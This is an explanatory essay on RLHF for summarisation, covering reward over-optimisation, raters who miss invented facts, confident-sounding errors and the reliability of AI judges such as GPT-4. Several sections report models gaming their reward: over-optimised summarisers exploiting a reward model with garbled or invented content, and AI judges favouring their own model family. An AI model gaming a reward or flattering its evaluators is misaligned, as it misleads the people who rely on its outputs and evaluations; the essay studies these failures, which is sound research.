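If *g* is 0.2 and *l* is 0.8, invented details increase the average reward as long as raters notice fewer than 20% of them. This is a simplification, since a reward model may learn to recognise the kinds of error that raters do notice. But it shows that raters who strongly dislike errors can still reward them on average if they miss enough of them.

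### Optimising too hard

In the over-optimisation experiment of 2020, Stiennon and colleagues controlled how hard they optimised each model by varying the penalty for drift from the supervised baseline. The quantity that training maximised was

score − β × ln(*P*<sub>RL</sub> / *P*<sub>base</sub>)

where *P*<sub>RL</sub> and *P*<sub>base</sub> are the probabilities of the summary under the model in training and under the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted.

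With the early reward model used in this experiment, a 1.3B model reached a KL divergence of 3.8 when β was 0.10 and 19 when β was 0.05. The RLHF models in the main results also had a β of 0.05, and reached 18 (1.3B) and 14 (6.7B). For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means that each token is, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as under the baseline. The garbled summary about taking up gymnastics came from a model with a divergence of 250, which corresponds to a factor of about 180.

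The researchers also tried a method without reinforcement learning, in which they sampled many summaries from the supervised baseline and kept the one with the highest reward model score. At the same average score, raters judged the two methods' summaries about equally good. This suggests that raters' preferences eventually fell because the researchers relied too heavily on the reward model's scores, whichever method they used to raise them.

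New human judgments revealed this failure, but it was easy to see because the most heavily optimised summaries were full of misspellings and strings of question marks. They probably also contained invented facts. The phrase "reasonable compromise offer" appears in summaries of posts about an unrepaired fridge, a roommate who pockets a guest's rent, and a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, and it is unlikely that all three posters had made such an offer. The same invention would have been much harder to spot in well-written summaries.

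The experiment can't detect failures that the reward model and the raters share. If the reward model had predicted the raters' choices perfectly, predicted and actual preferences would have risen together, no matter how many errors the raters missed in the summaries.

### Which errors does the reward model recognise?

The final reward models did detect some errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that a tenant might keep the landlord's deposit, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

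The reward model did worse with smaller corrections. One summary described a friend smashing the author's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended with the author losing "a good friend". When a rater corrected "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64 points, which means the model predicted that raters would choose the corrected version only about 35% of the time.

The researchers also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model about a quarter of the time. Most posts in the collection come from forums about relationships and advice, where it is often right for a summary to end with a question. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward the question even when the post's author hadn't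 asked one.

### What do raters reward?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, looked for the features that led raters to choose one summary over another. They randomly sampled 5,000 comparisons from OpenAI's released data and had GPT-4 label the features of each summary, such as being fluent or containing two made-up facts. They then applied the Bradley-Terry model to the features instead of to the systems. If the winning summary is long and serves the post's purpose, and the losing one is short and contains a made-up fact, they count a win for each of the winner's two features over each of the loser's. Features that both summaries share cancel out.

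The strengths of all 37 features add up to 1, so the average is 0.027. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest.

| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Unambiguous | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 0.043 |
| No made-up facts | 0.038 |
| Among the longest quarter, in characters | 0.034 |
| Two made-up facts | 0.014 |
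| Among the shortest quarter, in characters | 0.014 |
| More than two made-up facts | 0.007 |

OpenAI's instructions listed accuracy above purpose and put style last, but in this analysis matching the post's purpose ranked first, matching its style third, and having no made-up facts seventh. A feature with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so having no made-up facts beats having more than two 85% of the time. Having a single made-up fact was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, which puts its strength between 0.017 and 0.032, so having none would beat having one only 54% to 69% of the time. Raters clearly penalized summaries with more than two made-up facts, but they penalized a single one much less.

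These data can't show whether raters overlooked single errors or noticed and forgave them. The ranking is also rough. In a manual check, GPT-4 labelled made-up facts correctly 89% of the time, and its mistakes would make accuracy look less important than it was. Hu and colleagues also found that good features tend to occur together, so a fluent summary may win partly because it is also accurate.

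Some of OpenAI's published examples show raters forgiving errors they had noticed. In one post, a young man who has been on a few dates isn't sure whether the girl sees him as her boyfriend, but his own TL;DR calls their feelings "obviously mutual". A rater gave the TL;DR 4 out of 7 for accuracy, which under the instructions means at least one substantial unsupported or contradictory statement, but 7 for coverage and 6 overall. The title of another post, used as its summary, got 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. Both overall scores are reasonable, since an accurate summary can be useless. Stiennon and colleagues report that coverage and overall quality were strongly correlated across their models.

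Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also found that factual errors lowered quality scores relatively little. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten types of error, and a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The texts were product descriptions, answers to how-to questions and summaries of news articles, and the published results combine all three. In a regression of the overall scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the source material had much smaller effects.

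The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. Asking raters about accuracy before asking for an overall score may therefore make them give errors more weight.

### Confident mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write cautiously, assertively or in other styles, without telling the raters. The researchers then checked a subset of the texts themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the raters and the researchers found an error, excluding refusals. Factual errors are false statements about the world. Inconsistencies misrepresent the material in the request, so they are closer to what accuracy means for a summary. Again, only some of the texts were summaries.

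| Instructed style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, but the researchers found the most errors in those same texts. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive style made the texts more accurate.

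The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their error rates have standard errors of around 5 points, and the apparent rise in errors from cautious to assertive texts could be chance. The gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is much too large to be chance, at least for the uninstructed and assertive texts. Some of the gap may come from the researchers being stricter, and they concede that their labels aren't entirely unbiased.

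Assertive texts also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. If raters like confident writing and find fewer errors in it, RLHF could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues present preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that RLHF was the cause.

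### How many errors do people find?

The best evidence on how often raters miss errors in summaries comes from Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*. They had several language models write a total of 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so raters could read both in full. Raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that it didn't misrepresent the story or add unsupported details.

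The choice of rater pool made an enormous difference. With four raters per summary, and a summary counting as faithful if at least three said so, workers on Mechanical Turk accepted 97% of the summaries and freelancers from Upwork 64%. Subbiah and colleagues then compared three more careful methods:

- Three freelancers judged each sentence and explained any error. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
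- Three of the researchers judged each summary and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.
- Three other freelancers judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

The researchers combined the results, removing false alarms from the third method, and concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful. They classed 20 of these as easy cases because all three methods had caught them, and the other 40 as hard cases.

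| Method | Summaries rejected | Truly unfaithful, out of 60 | Hard cases caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 43 | 23 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 30 |

(The paper's text says that the researchers judged 45% of the summaries faithful, but 43 rejections out of 96 leave 55%. The 45% seems to be the share they rejected.)

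Many of the errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, a character trades a gold coin for three silver ones, but the summary gives the number as 15. In another, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions caught this second error. The suggestions also misled them, as the 15 false alarms show.

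All three methods probably missed some errors. The freelancers working sentence by sentence and the researchers rejected 24 of the same summaries. If the two groups had found errors independently, the expected total would be 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63 unfaithful summaries. But errors that are hard for one group to find are usually hard for the other, so the true number is likely to be higher.

The freelancers who judged single sentences agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. In OpenAI's headline evaluation, raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time, but they too could have missed the same errors as each other.

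Errors may also become harder to find as models improve. According to the freelancers' sentence-level judgments, all three raters caught the error in 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by older models, but in only 5 of the 20 by newer ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old themselves). The trend is uncertain because the numbers are small and the newer models summarised different and somewhat longer stories.

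### Books that the raters hadn't read

Checking accuracy is much harder when the source is a whole novel. OpenAI therefore split the task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Models trained on smaller parts of the task helped people give feedback on the larger parts, so raters could supervise and evaluate the models quickly without reading the entire book.

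Comparing a later summary only with the chapter summaries makes the work affordable, but a rater can then judge only how well the model condensed its material, not whether that material was true to the book. Suppose the summary of one chapter says that the butler stole the letter, when it was actually the gardener. If a later summary repeats the mistake, the rater will accept it because it matches the chapter summary. To catch the mistake, she would have to know the book or go back to the chapter.

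The book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books, while the 6.7B model had a 70% win rate on Reddit posts. The two figures measure different things, and a careful summary of a novel is a much higher standard than a hurried TL;DR. Still, a high win rate on short posts is a poor guide to how well the method works on long texts.

OpenAI also had a model use the summaries to answer questions about books and film scripts, and the results were competitive on NarrativeQA, a standard test of such question answering. A summary's ability to impress readers matters less in this kind of test, because the summary must contain the information needed for the answer. But the test can't detect invented events that the questions don't cover.

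### Rewarding accuracy directly

Developers could try to address the errors that raters miss by rewarding a summariser when a program finds that its statements agree with the source. The best automatic method that Subbiah and colleagues tested, in which GPT-4 checked a summary claim by claim, had a balanced accuracy of 65% (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries), while guessing would give 50%. It caught 21 of the 40 hard cases. Training with such a checker would teach a summariser to avoid the errors that the checker detects, but not the others. If the training went too far, the summariser could also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, as OpenAI's over-optimised models did with the reward model.

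A reward for accuracy alone would also favour saying very little. The post title that scored 7 for accuracy and 2 overall would do well, and so would the copied sentences from OpenAI's 2019 study. Training would need a separate reward for covering the important points, and the researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for coverage.

To find out whether such training worked, researchers would still need people to check the summaries for errors. Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several methods and groups of raters, because each method and group in their study found errors that the others missed.

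### The accuracy scores from 2020

In the 2020 study, OpenAI's raters scored accuracy separately, and the RLHF models beat the supervised baselines on accuracy too. These scores are good evidence because the posts had at most 512 tokens and the summaries fewer than 48, so raters had far less to check than in a short story. The RLHF models also scored higher despite writing longer summaries, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

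The published examples suggest that at least some raters checked carefully. One news article described an airline removing a family from a plane because of a crying toddler. The 1.3B RLHF model wrote that "the incident was later determined to have been justified", and a rater gave the summary a 4 for accuracy. The 6.7B model's summary correctly attributed this view to the airline and got a 7.

If raters miss half of the errors in both models' summaries, the more accurate model will still seem more accurate. The comparison is unfair when one model's errors are harder to notice. Suppose two models each make errors in 30% of their summaries. If raters notice half of one model's errors and a third of the other's, they will find errors in 15% and 10% of the summaries, and the second model will seem more accurate.

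RLHF could produce this difference. Training discourages the errors that raters notice, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones they miss. A good overall impression may also raise a summary's accuracy score. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing raters texts that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the texts irrelevant but didn't make their statements false, yet raters reported more factual errors in them.

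Accuracy probably did improve on short Reddit posts, because the raters could read the post and had clear instructions for scoring errors. The size of the improvement is less certain, and the scores are weak evidence about summaries of stories or books, where people miss many more errors. OpenAI had already made summaries with people's roles reversed, but it reports only how the reward models scored them. Mixing some of these into the raters' ordinary work, along with summaries containing subtler changes to numbers and dates, would have been a simple way to measure how many errors the raters caught.

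## Can an AI judge stand in for the raters?

Careful human judgments are slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues estimated that having a language model choose between summaries costs less than a tenth as much as paying people to do it. Many of the win rates published for the Reddit posts since 2023 therefore come from AI judges, and interpreting them depends on a much smaller set of comparisons that people also judged.

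The most important of these checks is in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a simpler alternative to RLHF, known as DPO. DPO trains the supervised baseline directly on raters' choices, making the summaries they chose more probable and the ones they rejected less so. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the posters' own TL;DRs about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers then recruited people to check whether GPT-4's judgments could be trusted.

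### The human study

The study compared PPO at temperature 0 with three other systems, chosen for their range of results according to GPT-4: DPO at temperature 0.25 had done well, the supervised baseline at temperature 0.25 moderately, and PPO at temperature 1 badly.

The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, who were each assigned 25 pairs of summaries. Two people judged each of the 150 pairs for DPO and the 100 pairs for PPO at temperature 1, but one person judged each of the 125 pairs for the supervised baseline. The researchers excluded one volunteer who answered too late, along with the roughly 1% of remaining cases where raters said they couldn't tell, which left 593 judgments.

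GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to choose which summary better summarised the most important points in the post. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The researchers tried the concise prompt because, with the simple one, GPT-4 favoured long and repetitive summaries more than people did.

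| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Supervised baseline | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, rater with rater | 65% | – | 87% |
| Agreement, rater with GPT-4 (simple) | 70% | 77% | 86% |
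| Agreement, rater with GPT-4 (concise) | 67% | 79% | 85% |

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for people, since it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The agreement rates support this, but the win rates are less reassuring. With both prompts and in all three match-ups, GPT-4 gave the challenger a lower win rate against PPO at temperature 0 than the human raters did.

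The middle column matters most for the gains from RLHF because it compares an RLHF model with a supervised baseline. Reversing its percentages shows that the raters preferred the RLHF model 57% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-4's judgments alone would have indicated a clear improvement from reinforcement learning, but the raters' judgments are only weak evidence of one, because there were 122 of them and the 57% has a standard error of 4.5 points.

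### How can a judge agree with raters and still get the win rate wrong?

An agreement rate counts disagreements without regard to which system they favour. Let *x* be the share of comparisons in which the AI judge picks the system being tested and the rater picks its opponent, and *y* the share in which it is the other way round. Then

agreement rate = 1 − *x* − *y*

AI judge's win rate = raters' win rate + *x* − *y*

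As with experts and crowdworkers, disagreements between an AI judge and the raters cancel out in the win rate when they go in opposite directions. If they all favor the same side, the judge's win rate is off by the full disagreement rate, so a judge that agrees with raters 70% of the time could be off by up to 30 percentage points.

Solving the two equations for the DPO match-up gives the following shares, assuming that the win rates and agreement rates cover the same judgments:

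| DPO against PPO at temperature 0 | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-4 picks DPO, rater picks PPO (*x*) | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 picks PPO, rater picks DPO (*y*) | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| Error in GPT-4's win rate | −11 points | −4 points |

The simple prompt matched the raters' individual choices slightly more often, yet its win rate was much further from theirs. It even put DPO narrowly behind, when the raters had put it ahead. (The raters' 58% has a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 65%, so DPO's lead was probably real but could have been small.)

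The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the raters'. That was sensible, but they chose it using the same judgments they present as evidence for it, so it may match new judgments less closely. The volunteers had also answered the simple prompt's exact question, so the concise prompt's extra wording worked by offsetting GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries. It may not offset that bias by the right amount for other summaries.

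The human study also left out the comparison the paper relies on most, the one against TL;DRs that produced the 61% and 57% win rates. Raters only compared one model's summary with another's. The study included no news articles either, though GPT-4 also judged the two methods on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where DPO had a 36% win rate against the reference summaries and PPO had 26%, both at temperature 0.

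### Substitutes for the substitute

Later papers reused the prompts without repeating the human study. *β-DPO* (2024) uses the simple prompt for its summarisation win rates, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) uses the concise one. The two prompts gave win rates 7 points apart for the same DPO model, so a difference of that size between two papers' win rates may come from the wording of the prompt.

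*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaced GPT-4 as the judge with PairRM, a reward model that is faster and cheaper to run. The researchers checked PairRM on 256 Reddit posts, using summaries from two models at several temperatures. Its win rates were similar to GPT-4's, and it generally ranked the systems in the same order. But the check was only against GPT-4, and a different version from the one compared with the Stanford volunteers. Using PairRM to estimate what people would think of the summaries therefore means trusting both its agreement with GPT-4 and GPT-4's agreement with people.

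Repeating cheap AI judgments on the same summaries can also make a small test look large. Suppose researchers have an AI judge compare summaries of 50 posts five times each and report a win rate based on 250 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error near 50% would be about 3 points. But an AI judge usually gives much the same verdict each time it sees the same pair. If its repeated verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, the 250 judgments carry as much information as 54 independent ones, and the standard error is almost 7 points. Judging 250 different posts once each would take the same number of judgments and avoid the problem.

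### Human training with an AI test, and the reverse

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the reconstruction of OpenAI's 2020 training process, trained its reward models on comparisons by OpenAI's raters but used an AI judge for testing. GPT-3.5 compared the finished models' summaries with the TL;DRs, using a version of the concise prompt that also mentioned accuracy, coverage and coherence.

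GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best rebuilt 6.9B model nearly 80% of the time, while OpenAI's raters had preferred those of a 6.7B model 70% of the time. The rebuilt model may be better, or GPT-3.5 may be a more lenient judge than the raters. GPT-3.5 also preferred the RLHF models more often when their summaries were longer, which the team notes could reflect either a bias toward longer summaries or a real improvement.

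The AI judge did detect when training had gone badly wrong. Two of the smallest models drifted very far from the supervised baseline and began to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". They got higher reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the TL;DRs less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's raters had exposed the same kind of failure in 2020, so an AI judge seems to be an adequate replacement for human raters in detecting it.

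It is less clear whether GPT-3.5 would detect a subtler problem. The largest reward model matched GPT-3.5's choices about 77% of the time, but matched human choices in OpenAI's validation data only 69% of the time. Some of that gap is expected, because individual human choices contain random error that no model can predict. But the reward model and GPT-3.5 may also share preferences that people don't have, in which case GPT-3.5 would rate a summariser trained to score well on the reward model more highly than human readers would.

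The project therefore reproduced OpenAI's training more directly than it reproduced OpenAI's results with human raters. The team released its models, so other researchers could hire raters to test those results directly.

In their RLAIF experiment, Lee and colleagues instead used a large language model, PaLM 2 L, to supply the choices for training, and had people judge the results. For each post, three raters ranked the summaries from the different models, with no ties allowed. They preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the RLHF model. In direct comparisons between the RLAIF and RLHF models, each won half the time, and both beat the TL;DRs about 80% of the time.

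This is good evidence that an AI judge's choices can train a summariser about as well as human choices, but weaker evidence that an AI judge can measure the result. Training only requires choices that move the model in a useful direction, so a judge that exaggerates every improvement would still work. A test also has to get the size of the improvement right.

PaLM 2 L agreed with OpenAI's raters on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people that OpenAI reported. The comparison is biased toward the AI judge because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the rater was highly confident, which are easier, while OpenAI's figures include close calls. A fair comparison would need a second rater's choices on the same filtered pairs.

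An AI judge also played a small part in preparing the human test. For each trained model, the researchers shortlisted four versions with high rewards, had a language model estimate their win rates against the supervised baseline, and looked through about a dozen summaries themselves before choosing which version to evaluate. Any bias in that language model could have influenced which summaries the raters saw.

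### Order, length and family resemblance

AI judges can be very sensitive to which summary comes first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries in each pair, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56% of cases and almost always chose the second. To correct for this, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This is harder to do with human raters, because they remember what they have read.

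More recent models are better, but they still have this problem. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI judges from 2024 and 2025 on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Only 25 of the 243 instructions ask for a summary. On average, the judges gave the same verdict in 65% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped. The figure was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 31% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the judges tended to favour the first answer, although GPT-5 slightly favoured the second.

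Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer answers more than people did. They picked the longer one 65% of the time on average, compared with 60% for human raters. In judgments of overall quality, the difference between judges and people was close to zero when the two answers were similar in length, and 9 points when one was at least twice as long. If this applies to summaries, it should matter less for Reddit posts, where RLHF typically added only a few words, than for tasks without a length limit. Longer answers also tend to differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

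An AI judge can also favour particular models. In nine of the twelve pairings that Mikhailov and colleagues examined, the judge preferred answers by itself or a related model by 5 to 11 points more than the preferences of people and unrelated judges would predict. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4. A company that uses one of its models to judge another could easily measure an improvement of this size where there isn't one.

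Using several AI judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other more than they did with people (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). On 9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human rater disagreed. The five judges' majority vote was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only one person judged each pair, so some of these disagreements must be due to rater error, but random human error can't explain why the AI judges agree so well with each other.

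Asking an AI judge for an explanation does not reveal which of its verdicts are wrong. When a judge had disagreed with the rater, people who read only its explanation identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the rater's verdict 2% of the time. The explanations were coherent arguments for the wrong choice. In an extreme case from the DPO paper's separate dialogue test, a user asked "what is 7 plus 2", and GPT-4 chose the response "11" over the alternative, calling it direct and accurate.

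### Correcting AI judgments with a small human sample

Researchers can estimate an AI judge's bias by having raters judge a random sample of the same material. In an invented example, an AI judge compares summaries from an RLHF model and a supervised baseline on 5,000 posts, and the RLHF model wins on 66% of them. The standard error is 0.7 points, so the result looks precise. The researchers draw another 400 posts at random from the same collection and have both the AI judge and a rater compare the two summaries of each post.

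| 400 posts | AI judge picks RLHF model | AI judge picks baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater picks RLHF model | 208 | 32 | 240 |
| Rater picks baseline | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

The RLHF model's win rate on these posts is 60% according to the raters and 68% according to the AI judge. The AI judge therefore seems to overstate the win rate by 8 points, and subtracting this from the 66% gives a corrected win rate of 58%. In general,

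corrected win rate = *R* + *w* × (*A*<sub>large</sub> − *A*<sub>small</sub>)

where *R* is the raters' win rate on the small sample, *A*<sub>large</sub> and *A*<sub>small</sub> are the AI judge's win rates on the large and small samples, and *w* is a weight. With *w* = 1, this is the calculation above: 60 + (66 − 68) = 58. The AI judge liked the RLHF model a little better on the 400 posts than on the 5,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to suit it, so the formula adjusts the raters' figure down.

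This correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate more precise. The corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for the raters' 60% alone. The AI judge agreed with the raters on 304 of the 400 posts (76%), and at that rate its errors on individual posts add about as much noise as the large sample removes.

A smaller weight works better. With *w* = 0.5, the corrected win rate is 59% and the standard error falls to 2.2 points, about what the researchers would get from 510 human judgments alone. The 5,000 AI judgments therefore save them from collecting roughly 110 more human ones.

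Higher agreement would make the full correction much more precise. If the AI judge had agreed with the raters on 90% of the posts, with the same 8-point bias, the correction would have been as precise as about 860 human judgments. But the raters' own mistakes probably make 90% agreement impossible. The simple model of random error implied that OpenAI's raters were right 84% of the time. If so, even an AI judge that always picked the better summary would match a single rater only 84% of the time.

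### When the correction fails

The calculation assumes that the AI judge has the same bias on the large sample as on the small one. Random sampling ensures this within a single match-up, but researchers would often like to estimate the bias once and apply it to every system they test. This is risky because the bias may differ between systems. In the DPO results with the concise prompt, the win rate based on GPT-4's judgments was 4 points too low for DPO and 11 points too low for the supervised baseline. Adding 4 points to the baseline's 32% would give 36%, which is 7 points below the raters' 43%. The samples were small, so some of the difference between the two biases may be chance, but that is also a reason not to rely on a correction estimated from another match-up.

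A sample of easy pairs would make the AI judge look better than it is, and filtering for confident choices probably had this effect in Google's experiment. Changing the judge's prompt or version also requires new human judgments.

Correcting for the AI judge's bias is least reliable when developers also use the judge to train or select their models. Training then rewards whatever the judge overrates, so the judge's bias in the model's favour will tend to grow. OpenAI's early reward model similarly became less accurate as researchers optimised harder against it. A correction based on the bias measured halfway through training would therefore be too small by the end.

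Even a perfect correction of the AI judge's verdicts only recovers what the raters would have said, so it can't remove a bias that the raters share with the judge.
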